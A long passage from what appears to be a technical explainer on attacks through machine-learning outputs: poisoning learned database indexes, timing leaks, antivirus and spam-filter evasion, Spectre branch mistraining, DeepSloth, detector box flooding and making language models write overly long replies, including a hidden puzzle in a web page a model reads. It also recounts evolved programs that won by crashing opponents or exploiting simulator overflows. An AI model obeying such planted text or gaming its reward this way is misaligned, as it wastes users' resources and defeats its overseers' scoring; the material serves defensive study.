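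The factor of 120 is mostly due to the index's small initial size. On six of the seven datasets with 200 million keys, the attack added about 80,000 segments, or one for every 250 inserted keys. YCSB had the fewest segments before the attack. The largest relative increase in the paper is 35,770 times, for PGM++, a newer version of the index that grew from about 50 bytes to 1.7 megabytes.

On the YCSB dataset, the poisoned PGM-index takes up 1.2 megabytes, compared with 15.6 megabytes for a B+-tree, a common form of B-tree. A lookup takes about 0.8 microseconds in either. Before the attack, the PGM-index was faster than the B+-tree and more than a thousand times smaller. The attack removed the speed advantage and much of the memory advantage on this dataset, but it left the owner no worse off than with a B+-tree. On a few other datasets, the poisoned PGM-index was slower than the B+-tree,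 by about 10% at most.

Sato and colleagues name two open-source projects outside research that use this index, the search engine Manticore Search and the database Infinity. They did not test any defences but suggest moving suspicious keys to a separate structure, although such keys are hard to tell from legitimate ones. Another option is to fill the vulnerable gaps with placeholder keys in advance, but the index would then take up the extra memory even without an attack.

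### Attacking ALEX while it runs

The attacks described so far add keys before the database builds its index. ALEX accepts keys at any time, so any user allowed to insert records can attack it for as long as the database accepts the insertions. Schuster and colleagues found a series of insertions that made ALEX's memory use grow exponentially. The insertions crashed a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory within seconds and a server with 512 gigabytes in about ten minutes.

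Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2023), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, exhaust the memory with a few hundred insertions of duplicate keys. An algorithmic complexity attack is one in which a small amount of input causes a disproportionate amount of work. This one proceeds as follows:

1. Copies of a key pile up in one of ALEX's arrays, and operations on that array become slow.
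2. ALEX splits the array by halving the range of keys it covers.
3. All the copies fall into the same half, so the problem remains and ALEX splits that half again.
4. The level above holds a list of pointers to the arrays. When a split leaves no room in the list, ALEX doubles its length.

Ten doublings make the list 1,024 times as long. The attacker does not need to know the data or ALEX's internal state, but the database must allow duplicate keys.

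A second attack targets the gaps in the arrays. By default, ALEX keeps each array between 60% and 80% full and enlarges any array that passes the upper limit. The attacker works out which arrays to push over that limit to waste the most memory for a given number of added keys. Adding 1% to 30% more keys raised memory use by up to 31%. This is a modest result, since the added keys need some space anyway, and the attacker has to know at least part of the index's internal state.

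The third attack uses up processor time. Yang and colleagues insert runs of consecutive keys, which pull the data away from the fitted lines and force ALEX to refit them repeatedly. An attacker who knows ALEX's internal state can choose which arrays to target, and otherwise can pick them at random. The attacker's insertions made up 2.5% to 10% of the workload when the other users mostly wrote data, and 0.5% to 2% when they mostly read it.

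*Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (Jue, 2026) compared poisoning before construction with insertions into a running ALEX index. In both cases, the attacker added 5% to 20% more keys. For the running index, Jue tested an attacker who picks keys at random from the whole range and one who sees the index's internal state and inserts next to the longest full stretch of the largest array. By the end, the random attacker had often done at least as much damage as the informed one. The damage was smallest for a dataset of Facebook keys, because most insertions fell into a small part of the existing order and affected only that part of the index. Jue did not evaluate defences.

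### Why the measured slowdowns differ

The largest slowdowns in these papers range from almost nothing to more than a thousandfold.

| Index | When the attacker adds keys | Keys added | Largest slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear regression | Before construction | 20% | 1.6 times | Sato and colleagues |
| RMI | Before construction | 10% | 1.33 times | Sato and colleagues |
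| PGM-index | Before construction | 10% | 1.22 times | Sato and colleagues |
| ALEX | Before construction | 5–20% | 1.03 times | Jue |
| ALEX | While running | 5–20% | 2.8 times | Jue |
| ALEX | While running | 0.5–10% of the workload | 1,641 times | Yang and colleagues |

The last two rows both describe insertions into a running ALEX index, but the experiments measured different things. Jue inserted a batch of keys, then timed only lookups after the insertions had stopped. Yang and colleagues measured how many operations the index completed per second during the attack, so their figure includes the time ALEX spent refitting its models, which the attack is designed to increase. Both results could therefore be correct, in which case the attack would slow the database far more for people using it during the attack than for those who arrive afterward.

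It is also unclear how much of Jue's 2.8 times is due to the attack. Randomly chosen keys caused about as much damage as carefully chosen ones, so ordinary insertions might slow ALEX down in much the same way. Testing a B-tree with the same insertions would have helped, but Jue included one only in the tests of poisoning before construction. Jue raises a related doubt about earlier work, suggesting that some of the harm attributed to attacks may simply reflect learned indexes' sensitivity to how keys are distributed.

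Poisoning before construction causes small slowdowns in every study. ALEX may do best because it places each key where its model predicts, which keeps later searches short. But Jue's tests used at most 100,000 keys, and much of an index that small can fit in the processor's fast cache memory, where a longer search takes little extra time. The PGM-index tests used at least 2,000 times as many keys.

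An attack that works on one design may fail on another. The runs of consecutive keys that overload ALEX usually fit into a single segment of a PGM-index, so they add few segments. PGM-ATTACK therefore has to choose the position and length of each run carefully.

All of these measurements come from benchmarks on the researchers' own machines, not from attacks on live services. The poisoning attacks also assume that the attacker knows every legitimate key. This is plausible for a public dataset that anyone can contribute to, but much less so for a company's customer records. Yang and colleagues point to databases that many applications share, such as those at Meta and Google, but acknowledge that most such databases don't use learned indexes yet.

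Exhausting ALEX's memory is the most realistic of the attacks, since it takes a few hundred insertions and no special knowledge. It is also the clearest case where the local search gives no protection, because the database crashes before returning an answer.

### What response times reveal about other users

Users who share a database often have different permissions, and the database stops them from reading each other's records. However, they commonly share one index and one query optimiser, which decides how to carry out each query. If either contains a model fitted to everyone's data, each user's response times depend partly on what the others have stored or asked.

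Schuster and colleagues developed a method for finding weaknesses of this kind. The analyst first identifies where a model adds a flow of information, such as from past queries to future response times, and where it worsens the system's worst case. The analyst then considers three attacks on the model: inputs that cause bad predictions, poisoned training data, and leaks of training data. Finally, the analyst asks who could carry out each attack in practice, such as another user of the database or an outsider who can only tamper with the training or observe side effects.

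Attackers of learned systems never see the model's prediction, only its effect on running time or memory use, so the usual ways of estimating a gradient or copying the model do not apply directly. They often can't choose the training labels either. When a query optimiser learns from how long queries take, for example, the database measures those times, and attackers can influence them only through the queries they send.

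These limits did not prevent leaks in two of the systems that Schuster and colleagues attacked. The first was BAO, a learned query optimiser that, according to the paper, Microsoft uses in production. BAO records how long queries take and uses those times to choose faster plans for similar queries later. An attacker can run a query and reliably tell from its running time whether someone has run it before. A bank analyst might learn that a colleague has been researching a particular takeover target, even if the colleague's queries and results are hidden.

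The second was the PGM-index, whose worst-case guarantees limit how much an attacker can slow it down. Within those limits, lookup time still depends on how the index has divided up all the keys, including other users' keys. By timing lookups of their own keys, an attacker could infer how the other users' keys were distributed. This does not directly reveal any record, but the distribution itself can be sensitive. If the keys were salaries or dates of diagnosis, for example, it would show where they cluster.

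Leaks of this kind are older than learned databases. Processor caches and branch predictors also adapt to recent activity, and attackers have long used timing to learn what other programs on the same machine are doing. Schuster and colleagues expect the problem to spread as more software adapts to its users.

Differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can influence the model, has been suggested as a partial remedy. Some leakage seems unavoidable in a shared model, because the model becomes faster by adapting to its users' data, and the attacker measures that speed. Separate models for each user would avoid the sharing, but each would have less data to learn from.

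### Wrong estimates of how many rows match

A query optimiser estimates how many rows each step of a query will produce, called the cardinality. Some databases use a learned model for these estimates, which gives an attacker another way to slow queries down.

Suppose a query asks for all orders by customers in one town. If the model predicts ten such customers, the optimiser may choose a plan that looks up each customer's orders separately. If there are actually a million, the database performs a million lookups to get the same answer it might have got much faster by reading through both tables once.

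An attacker who can insert or change rows may be able to cause such errors, because databases typically fit these models to their own contents or to past queries. Sato and colleagues cite two attacks on learned cardinality estimators. *PACE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses poisoning, and *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on All Learned Cardinality Estimators* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes a data-centric approach.

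A bad estimate can waste more time than a bad position prediction. When a learned index predicts the wrong position, the first comparison reveals the error and the index searches nearby. A database that chooses a plan from a bad estimate usually runs the whole plan, however long that takes.

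## Outputs that choose a branch or set the amount of work

A query optimiser with a bad estimate still runs valid code, but it takes the wrong branch. Many other programs use a model's output to choose a branch, and one of those branches may run a malicious file or deliver a fraudulent email. Model outputs also set how much work some programs do, such as how many layers of a network run or how much text a chatbot writes. An attacker who manipulates such an output can waste time and memory even though every step the program takes is valid.

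### A malware score that changed sign

Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product, uses a neural network to score Windows programs. It logs scores from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless. The security firm Skylight Cyber raised the score of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, from −852 to +999 by adding text to the end of the file (*Cylance, I Kill You!*, 2019).

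The product calculated a score in four steps:

1. It extracted properties from the file, such as its time stamp, its number of sections and the text strings in it.
2. It compared these with lists stored in the model. For example, it looked up the time stamp in 3,523 date ranges. Each match raised or lowered some of 7,000 features.
3. It multiplied the features by three matrices in turn, which reduced them to 256 numbers, then another 256, then one.
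4. It measured how close the file was to a few dozen known families of programs, and a close match could override the score.

If $x$ is the list of features, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the matrices and $\varphi$ is a function that squeezes each number into a fixed range, step 3 is roughly

$$s = \varphi\left(C\,\varphi\left(B\,\varphi(Ax)\right)\right)$$

The model file was encrypted, but the researchers could score any file by calling the product's scoring function from a small program they wrote.

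Many of the features are hard to change without breaking the malware, but text strings are easy to add because the product's parser also read text placed after the end of a program, which never runs. To find strings that the network associated with harmless files, Skylight Cyber's researchers looked at the families in step 4. One was named after an online game, Rocket League, which suggested that Cylance's engineers had once corrected a false alarm about the game and perhaps retrained the network to favour it. The researchers bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of strings from it and appended them to Mimikatz. They later cut this to 60 kilobytes by keeping only strings that appeared in the model's lists.

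The file still contained everything that had earned it the score of −852. The network's score combined evidence that a file was malicious with evidence that it was harmless, so an attacker could outweigh any amount of malicious code by adding enough harmless-looking text, without a gradient search.

The same strings worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports a success rate of about 85%, and Cylance's internal tests gave 50%. An attacker would hardly care about the difference, since an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

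Cylance issued a patch on 21 July 2019, three days after the researchers published. It made the parser detect tampering, strengthened the model against features with too much weight and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop these particular strings but thought the remaining features almost certainly left an attacker enough freedom to bypass detection. Cylance called the problem "fully remediated". In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the enterprise edition.

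Other programs can act on the same score. Cortex XSOAR's *Cylance Protect v2* documents a connector for software that automates a security team's responses. The connector uses scores from −100 to 100, with a default file threshold of −59. If that scale is the one in the logs divided by ten, Mimikatz went from −85 to almost 100, so no sensible threshold would have caught it.

### Copying an email filter from its scores

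Skylight Cyber could run Cylance's product on its own machines. Outsiders can't normally do that with a company's email filter, but Proofpoint's filter disclosed its scores in the headers of the messages it processed. If an outsider wrote to an address that didn't exist, the mail server behind the filter could send the message back with the scores still attached.

In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published code that uses such scores to train a copy of the model. *ProofPoint Evasion*, a case summary in the AI attack database PromptRiskDB, describes the method. The researchers chose one score, `mlxlogscore`, because it correlated with several others. It generally ranged from 1 to 999, with higher scores meaning safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict it from the words in a message, ignoring word order.

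The researchers could test as many words as they liked on their local copy of the filter without sending any email. Samples that scored well included words such as "calculation", "asset" and "tyson", while samples that scored badly included "software", "99" and "unsub". The researchers used this to write malicious emails that received better scores from the real filter. The copy was more likely than an ordinary substitute model to make the same mistakes as the real filter because it was trained on labels from that filter.

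The weakness has an entry in the public catalogue, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), but Proofpoint disputes its practical importance. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company argues that `mlxlogscore` is an interim value that the product does not use directly to block spam. It adds that this part of the product does not detect malware, that the spam rules are updated every five minutes, and that the vast majority of customers also use a newer engine, which adapts in real time to each recipient. The company rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10.

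These points make a lasting bypass harder, though an interim value can still influence a final decision. According to PromptRiskDB's summary, the emails got past the live system, but neither account gives a success rate.

Proofpoint recommends rejecting mail to invalid addresses before it reaches the next server. Customers can also remove the score headers. Both measures deprive the attacker of training data without changing the model.

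### Why memory checks find nothing

NIST classifies the Proofpoint flaw as CWE-697, incorrect comparison. This is an odd choice because the score itself is misleading, and a comparison such as `score > 0.8` gives the right result for that score.

Neither attack corrupts memory, because both paths after the comparison are legitimate code, as with the test on `score` in the cropping program. Rewriting the program in Java or Rust would not prevent either attack. Tools that look for out-of-bounds accesses would not detect them, and neither would a tester who feeds the program random files and waits for a crash.

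A range check doesn't help either, because +999 is a valid score that many harmless files presumably get. Something other than the model would have to examine the file to detect the error, and if that could be done reliably, the product might not need the model.

Once the antivirus product lets Mimikatz run, the operating system allows it to do anything the user who started it is permitted to do. To get the same result from a memory error, an attacker would first have to gain control of what the program executes. Steering the branch avoids that step because the program's own code already includes a path that lets the file run.

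A threshold is also easier to hit than an exact position in memory, since any score above 0.8 passes the test.

### Processors that learn to predict branches

Processors also contain small learned models whose outputs select the next instructions. When a program reaches `if i < length`, the value of `length` may have to come from main memory, which can take a few hundred clock cycles. In the meantime, the processor predicts the outcome and runs the instructions on the predicted path, which is called speculative execution. It keeps the results if the prediction was right; otherwise, it discards them and starts again on the other path.

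A simple predictor keeps a counter from 0 to 3 for each branch. It adds one when the program takes the branch, subtracts one when it doesn't, and predicts "taken" at 2 or 3. To also use patterns in earlier branches, a designer can provide a separate counter for every possible history. A history of 30 branches then requires 2³⁰ counters, more than a billion.

In 2001, Jiménez and Lin, in *Dynamic Branch Prediction with Perceptrons*, replaced the counters with a perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. It represents each of the last $h$ branches as $x_i$ = +1 if taken and −1 if not, and computes

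$$y = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i x_i$$

The processor predicts "taken" if $y$ is at least zero. After the branch has gone one way or the other ($t$ = +1 or −1), it adjusts the weights if the prediction was wrong or if $|y|$ was no greater than a limit $\theta$:

$$w_0 \leftarrow w_0 + t, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + t\,x_i$$

A perceptron needs only 31 weights for a history of 30 branches, and Seznec (2019) describes these weights as signed 8-bit integers. Jiménez and Lin found that, with 4 kilobytes of hardware, the perceptron predictor's misprediction rate was 10.1% lower than that of gshare, a well-known predictor based on counters. A perceptron can't learn every pattern. For example, if a branch depends on whether two earlier branches went the same way, no set of weights on those two branches predicts it correctly in all four cases.

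Unlike a detector, this model trains continuously on the branch outcomes of running programs, so anyone who can control a branch's outcome can poison the model.

Suppose the history has three branches and all the weights start at zero. Jiménez and Lin's formula for the limit, $\theta = 1.93h + 14$, gives about 19.8. An attacker makes the program take the branch repeatedly after the same history. Each run raises $y$ by 4, because all four weights move by one in the direction that increases it. After five runs $y$ is 20, which is above the limit, so training stops. If the condition then becomes false, the processor wrongly predicts "taken" the next six times it reaches the branch with that history, as $y$ falls through 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0.

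### Spectre and the traces in the cache

Spectre attacks put such wrong predictions to use. The simplest one needs a victim program with code like this:

```
if i < length:                    # correct bounds check
    v = table[i]                  # one byte, 0 to 255
    x = probe[v * 4096]
```

The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker has the program run this code several times with valid values of `i`, which trains the predictor to expect "taken".
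2. The attacker pushes `length` and `probe` out of the cache, a small, fast store of recently used memory.
3. The attacker supplies an `i` beyond the end of the table, chosen so that `table[i]` is a secret byte.
4. While the processor waits for `length`, it follows the prediction, reads the secret byte and uses it to load one element of `probe`.
5. `length` arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards `v` and `x`.
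6. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places in `probe` that the code could have loaded. One is much faster than the others because it is in the cache, and its position reveals the secret byte.

The bounds check in this program is correct, and under the programming language's semantics the out-of-bounds read never happens, so reviewing the source for missing checks would not find a problem. The attacker only needs to measure how long later reads take and never needs to see the predictor's output.

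When the processor corrects a wrong prediction, it restores the registers and prevents any speculative write from reaching memory, so the program's results are right. It leaves changes to the cache in place because the cache contains only copies of memory. Which copies the cache holds can affect how long a read takes but not the result of any calculation, and processor designers did not treat time as part of the result.

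Restoring the cache would also take extra work, because the processor would have to remember what each speculative load had displaced and fetch it again after a misprediction. Delaying speculative loads until the processor had confirmed the prediction would lose much of the benefit of predicting, since most predictions are right and programs spend a lot of time waiting for memory.

The attacker doesn't always need to train the victim's own branch, as *iEnFlow* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows in a study of the predictors in Apple's M1 to M4 processors. The paper assumes, partly from an Apple patent, that these predictors use a design called TAGE instead of a perceptron. TAGE combines a branch's address with histories of different lengths to select counters from several tables. If more than one table has a matching entry, the one with the longest history determines the prediction.

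To measure how far back the history goes, the team made one branch depend on a random bit, then ran a series of dummy branches and a test branch that depended on the same bit. With few dummy branches, the processor predicted the test branch almost perfectly, because the history still contained a trace of the first branch. With enough dummy branches, the prediction was wrong half the time. On the M1's faster cores, the address of a branch affected the history for up to 28 further branches.

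Once the researchers knew how the processor chose table entries, they could write a branch in an ordinary program that shared an entry with a branch in the kernel, the central, privileged part of the operating system. Training their own branch then changed the processor's prediction for the kernel's branch. They used this to demonstrate a Spectre attack and confirmed that the mistraining worked on both types of core in every processor they tested. Earlier Spectre attacks of this type on Apple processors had to train the kernel's branch directly, which limited them to code the attacker could call repeatedly with suitable values.

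They also used the predictor to find where macOS had placed its kernel in memory, a location the system randomises at startup to make attacks harder. The attack was over 95% accurate and bypassed a defence Apple had added against an earlier attack.

### Networks that stop early

The output of some neural networks determines how much of the network runs. A multi-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, attached to its intermediate layers. If an exit gives one class a high enough probability, the program returns that class and skips the remaining layers. Hard pictures therefore go through more layers than easy ones.

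*A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) introduces DeepSloth, an attack on these networks. It slightly changes a picture so that no exit's confidence is high enough to stop the computation.

Ordinary adversarial examples don't make an early-exit network do more work. They cause wrong predictions, but often with high confidence, so the network stops at least as early as before. One such attack made a ResNet-56 network faster while reducing its accuracy from 87% to 1%.

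DeepSloth instead aims for equal probabilities at every exit. With ten classes, each should get 0.1. This is the lowest confidence an exit can have, and also the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that some networks use in place of confidence. If $F_i$ is the output of exit $i$, $K$ is the number of exits and $u$ is the list of equal probabilities, the attacker looks for a change $v$ that minimises

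$$\sum_{i<K} L\left(F_i(x+v),\, u\right) \quad \text{with no pixel changed by more than } \epsilon = 0.03$$

The search is the same projected gradient descent that attackers use to cause misclassification.

To compare networks, Hong and colleagues defined a measure called efficacy. It is close to 1 if most pictures leave at the first exits and 0 if all go through the entire network. The table gives results for two standard collections of small pictures, with exit thresholds that allow a relative accuracy loss of up to 5%.

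| Network and pictures | Efficacy, normal | Efficacy, attacked | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 85% | 17% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 88% | 13% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 87% | 12% |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 55% | 7% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 57% | 2% |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 57% | 6% |

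The attacker can avoid most of the accuracy loss that would reveal the attack. When Hong and colleagues aimed for probabilities that slightly favoured the right class, VGG-16 kept an accuracy of 81% on CIFAR-10 with an efficacy of only 0.02. The owner would still see mostly correct answers but would pay more to run the model.

At worst, an attack of this kind removes the computation savings from early exits by making the program run the whole network, as a network without exits does for every picture. The consequences are more serious if the owner has planned for those savings. Hong and colleagues simulated a small device that runs the layers up to the first exit and sends a picture to a cloud server only if the prediction at that exit has low confidence. Each trip to the server takes about 11 milliseconds.

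On CIFAR-10, the device normally sends 5% of the pictures, so the average delay from these trips is about 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack, it sent 96% and the delay rose to about 11 milliseconds, roughly 20 times as long. On Tiny ImageNet, where it normally sends 67%, the delay rose from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds, about 1.5 times as long.

The paper's abstract says that the attack "amplifies the latency" by 1.5 to 5 times, which is easy to misread. The results section shows that this range is the ratio of the victim's extra delay to the attacker's effort. Preparing one picture took about 2 milliseconds on a powerful GPU, and the picture delayed the victim by about 4 to 10 milliseconds. The attack is therefore not very attractive to an attacker who has to pay for the GPU.

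An attacker would only need to compute a change once if it worked on any picture. Hong and colleagues found such universal changes, but they were much less effective than changes made for individual pictures. On CIFAR-10, the universal changes reduced VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.62 and MSDNet's only from 0.89 to 0.85. Random noise of the same strength reduced efficacy by 3% at most.

An attacker without access to the target network can prepare images using a substitute network. Images altered to attack MSDNet reduced VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, but those altered to attack VGG-16 had almost no effect on MSDNet. A substitute trained on a different set of classes, CIFAR-100, worked equally well against VGG-16. Images altered to attack MSDNet also reduced the average computation saved by SkipNet, which skips layers in the middle instead of stopping early, from about 50% to about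 32%.

Training on altered pictures gave limited protection. With the usual method, VGG-16 kept an efficacy of about 0.33 under attack, but its efficacy on normal pictures fell from 0.77 to 0.61 and its accuracy from 89% to 72%. The owner would therefore lose some of the computational saving in normal use to keep some during an attack. Hong and colleagues suggest looking instead for users whose pictures go past the early exits without stopping unusually often.

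### Candidate boxes in object detectors

An object detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same object. The program then removes the duplicates with a procedure called non-maximum suppression:

1. Discard every box with a score below a threshold.
2. Sort the remaining boxes by score.
3. Keep the box with the highest score, compare it with all the others and delete those that overlap it too much.
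4. Repeat step 3 with the boxes that are left.

The model's scores determine how many boxes, $n$, pass the first step. If none of them overlap, step 3 never deletes anything and the program compares all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

| Boxes after step 1 | Comparisons, at most | Time at one nanosecond each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.005 milliseconds |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.5 milliseconds |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 50 milliseconds |

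Increasing the number of boxes from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the number of comparisons by 10,100. At 30 frames a second, the program has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame, so this step alone would take too long with 10,000 boxes. In a car or a robot, the program would fall behind the camera.

To bring this about, an attacker needs many boxes above the score threshold and little overlap between them. Overlap matters a great deal. If all 10,000 boxes overlapped the first one, the program would delete them after 9,999 comparisons and be finished. If $s_i$ is the score of box $i$, $a_i$ its area as a fraction of the picture and $\tau$ the threshold, a suitable quantity to minimise is

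$$\sum_i \max(0,\; \tau - s_i) + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first sum pushes every score up to the threshold. The second shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less, and the constant $\lambda$ balances the two sums. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed could add a term that keeps the boxes around real objects in place. The extra boxes would still appear in the final output unless the program limits how many it returns.

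The slowdown in a real system would be smaller than the table shows, partly because the network takes the same time however many boxes pass the threshold. If that time is 10 milliseconds, going from 100 to 10,000 boxes raises the total from about 10 to 60 milliseconds, a factor of 6 rather than 10,100. A GPU may slow down even less because it makes many comparisons at once, but a cheap processor in a camera may take more than a nanosecond per comparison.

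The number of boxes is limited because a detector proposes a fixed number for each picture. A common version of the detector YOLO proposes 25,200 for a 640-by-640-pixel picture, which allows up to about 318 million comparisons. Some newer detectors learn to return one box per object and skip these comparisons, so this attack does not work on them.

### When a language model stops writing

A language model's vocabulary includes an end token, and the server stops generating when the selection step picks it. The number of passes through the model therefore depends on that token's probability at each step.

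If the end token has the same probability $p$ at every step, a reply contains $1/p$ tokens on average. Lowering $p$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore raises the average length from 100 tokens to 10,000, even though it hardly changes which token is most likely to come next. This example is simplified, because real probabilities vary from step to step and rise sharply where a sentence or an answer is complete.

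Most servers also set a maximum number of tokens, $N$. The average length is then

$$\frac{1 - (1-p)^N}{p}$$

With $p$ = 0.0001 and $N$ = 4,096, the expected reply length is about 3,360 tokens instead of 10,000. The attacker can still make the reply more than 30 times as long as one with $p$ = 0.01.

An attacker with the model's weights can search for a prompt that lowers the probability of the end token over many steps. This is harder than attacking a detector, because words can't change by small amounts and every change to the prompt changes the text the model generates. The attacker has to try word substitutions and run the model again to see their effect. If the model accepts pictures, the attacker can use the usual gradient search to change the pixels by small amounts.

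If the server always picks the most likely token, the end token can rank second at every step and never be chosen, so the reply never ends by itself. This commonly happens in loops, because a model that has written the same phrase several times often becomes more likely to write it again.

An attacker often needs none of this and can simply ask a chatbot to count to 100,000. Some servers also let a request set a minimum length, and they block the end token until the reply reaches it. Minimum length was one of the options in the requests that crashed vLLM. The search is more useful to an attacker who can't write the whole prompt, such as someone who controls a web page that a model reads for a user. The user or the company running the service would then pay for the extra tokens.

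Such an attacker has more ways to increase the amount of computation when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A difficult puzzle hidden in the page could make the reasoning much longer while the final answer stayed short and correct, and the user might notice only the delay.

Long replies also take up memory. The server stores numbers for each token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them when generating later tokens. A fairly small model with 32 layers that stores two lists of 1,024 16-bit numbers per layer uses 131,072 bytes for each token. A 10,000-token reply then occupies 1.3 gigabytes of GPU memory until the reply ends, and other users' requests may have to wait for that space.

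### A move that used up the memory

A model can also exhaust memory with a single output. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who were surprised by programs they had evolved. A clear example, which involved no attacker, comes from a 1997 competition in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board.

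Most of the students wrote conventional search programs. One entry was a neural network that took the board as input and returned the coordinates of its next move. An evolutionary algorithm produced it by randomly changing networks and keeping those that won. The network used an exponential in its output, so it could return the coordinates of very distant squares.

Networks that made such a move right away won many of their games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

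The account doesn't say how the opponents stored the board, but if a program used a square grid with one byte for each position, a small raw output could exhaust the computer's memory. A raw output of 9 gives a coordinate of $e^9$, or about 8,100. A grid of that width and height has 66 million positions, which would fill the memory of a computer with 64 megabytes. A raw output of 12 would require 26 gigabytes.

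The evolutionary algorithm found a fault in the opponents' code that an attacker would otherwise have had to search for. It measured success only by the number of wins and had no information about memory or how the other programs worked. Exploiting the fault was an easier way to win than playing well. The same could happen with any training method that rewards a model for results and lets its outputs reach other people's code.

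In another of the accounts, Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Some versions applied so much force that its value overflowed in the simulator and became zero. The simulator therefore calculated no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

In a third account, a system that repairs programs by evolution limited the processor time each candidate could use, to prevent endless computation. It produced candidates that slept forever without reaching the limit, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

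Lehman and colleagues selected these anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the anecdotes aren't evidence of how often such things happen. But the tic-tac-toe case shows that a learned output can crash other programs by making them allocate too much memory, even if nobody intended it. An infinite board has no last row, so an ordinary range check would not have been an obvious remedy. The opponents could have stored only the occupied squares, and the distant move would then have taken up a few bytes.

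## Checking outputs and proving their limits

Most sinks have a definite limit, although an infinite board has no edge to check against. The picture in the cropping program has 480 rows, and a vocabulary has a fixed number of tokens. A program can compare each model output with the limit before using it. A developer can also try to prove in advance that no input makes the model's output exceed it.

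### Six checks in order

Suppose the detector returns all six outputs as 32-bit floating-point numbers and the programmer has written ten handlers. In this version of the program, `require` rejects the picture unless its condition is true.

```
out = detector(image)

require(out holds six 32-bit floats)                   # 1. shape and type
score, class, x, y, w, h = out
require(all six are finite)                            # 2. finiteness
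require(score >= 0 and score <= 1)                     # 3. range
require(class >= 0 and class < 10)
require(x >= 0 and x < 640 and y >= 0 and y < 480)
require(w >= 1 and w <= 640 and h >= 1 and h <= 480)
class, x, y, w, h = round_down(class, x, y, w, h)      # 4. conversion
require(x + w <= 640 and y + h <= 480)                 # 5. relations
crop = copy_box(image, x, y, w, h)                     # 6. checks each index itself
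```

Checks of **shape and type** come first because the other checks have to read the outputs. If a new version of the detector returned only five numbers, trying to check the sixth could cause an out-of-bounds access. Machine-learning libraries often omit this check. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classified 3,049 vulnerabilities in five libraries and attributed 950 to poor control of resources such as arrays and memory, including failures to validate an array's shape. Many of the 3,049 came from searching code changes for words such as "crash" and "overflow", so the total probably includes bugs that nobody could exploit.

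A type check also has to cover the individual elements of an array. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) bypassed such a check in scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library. The library compared the types of the training and test arrays, but both had the type "object", which allows elements of different types. With very large numbers, mixing floating-point values and integers drastically changed the fitted model.

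The code checks **finiteness** separately mainly so that the operator can see in the log that the arithmetic failed. The range checks would reject NaN and infinity anyway, because `require` passes only when its condition is true.

Range checks come before conversion because converting a value that doesn't fit is undefined behaviour in C and C++. Lai and colleagues cite a TensorFlow flaw, CVE-2019-16778, in which code converted a 64-bit integer to a 32-bit one and then overran a buffer. A programmer who converts a checked value to a smaller type therefore has to check it again.

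Checking the **relations** between values catches the original memory leak. `y` = 470 and `h` = 50 are each in range, but their sum, 520, is not. Some detectors return a box's left and right edges instead of its width. If the left edge is 300 and the right edge is 260, both are valid columns, but the width is −40, which becomes 4,294,967,256 when stored as an unsigned 32-bit integer. The program should check that the left edge is less than the right edge.

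The relation checks come after the range checks so that the sums can't overflow, and after the conversion to integers because rounding can break the relations. For example, 100.5 + 539.5 is 640, but rounding both numbers up gives 101 + 540 = 641.

**The sink's own check** compares every index with the size of the picture. Earlier checks should make this unnecessary, but it helps if someone later calls `copy_box` from another part of the program with unchecked values. A similar gap occurred in vLLM, where a filter removed invalid token numbers from what went to the user but not from what went to the draft model. For a box of 120 by 150 pixels, the check adds 18,000 index tests, though a compiler can remove them if it can show that the index stays in range.

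### Rejecting or clamping

When an output fails a check, a program can reject it or clamp it (replace it with the nearest allowed value). Clamping is appealing because ordinary outputs often fall just outside the allowed range. An object detector may put the edge of a box two pixels outside the picture, and rejecting the photograph for that would annoy the user without making anyone safer.

But clamping can hide an attack. It would reduce `h` from 50 to 10 in the memory-leak example, and it would shrink a box of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels to the size of the whole picture. Neither box would leak memory, but the program would return a plausible crop and log nothing unusual, so the operator wouldn't find out that someone is probing the detector.

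Clamping can also make it easier for an attacker to reach a particular handler. If the program turns every class number above 9 into 9, then 71 of the detector's 80 classes lead to the last handler. An attacker can reach that handler by producing any of those 71 classes instead of one particular class.

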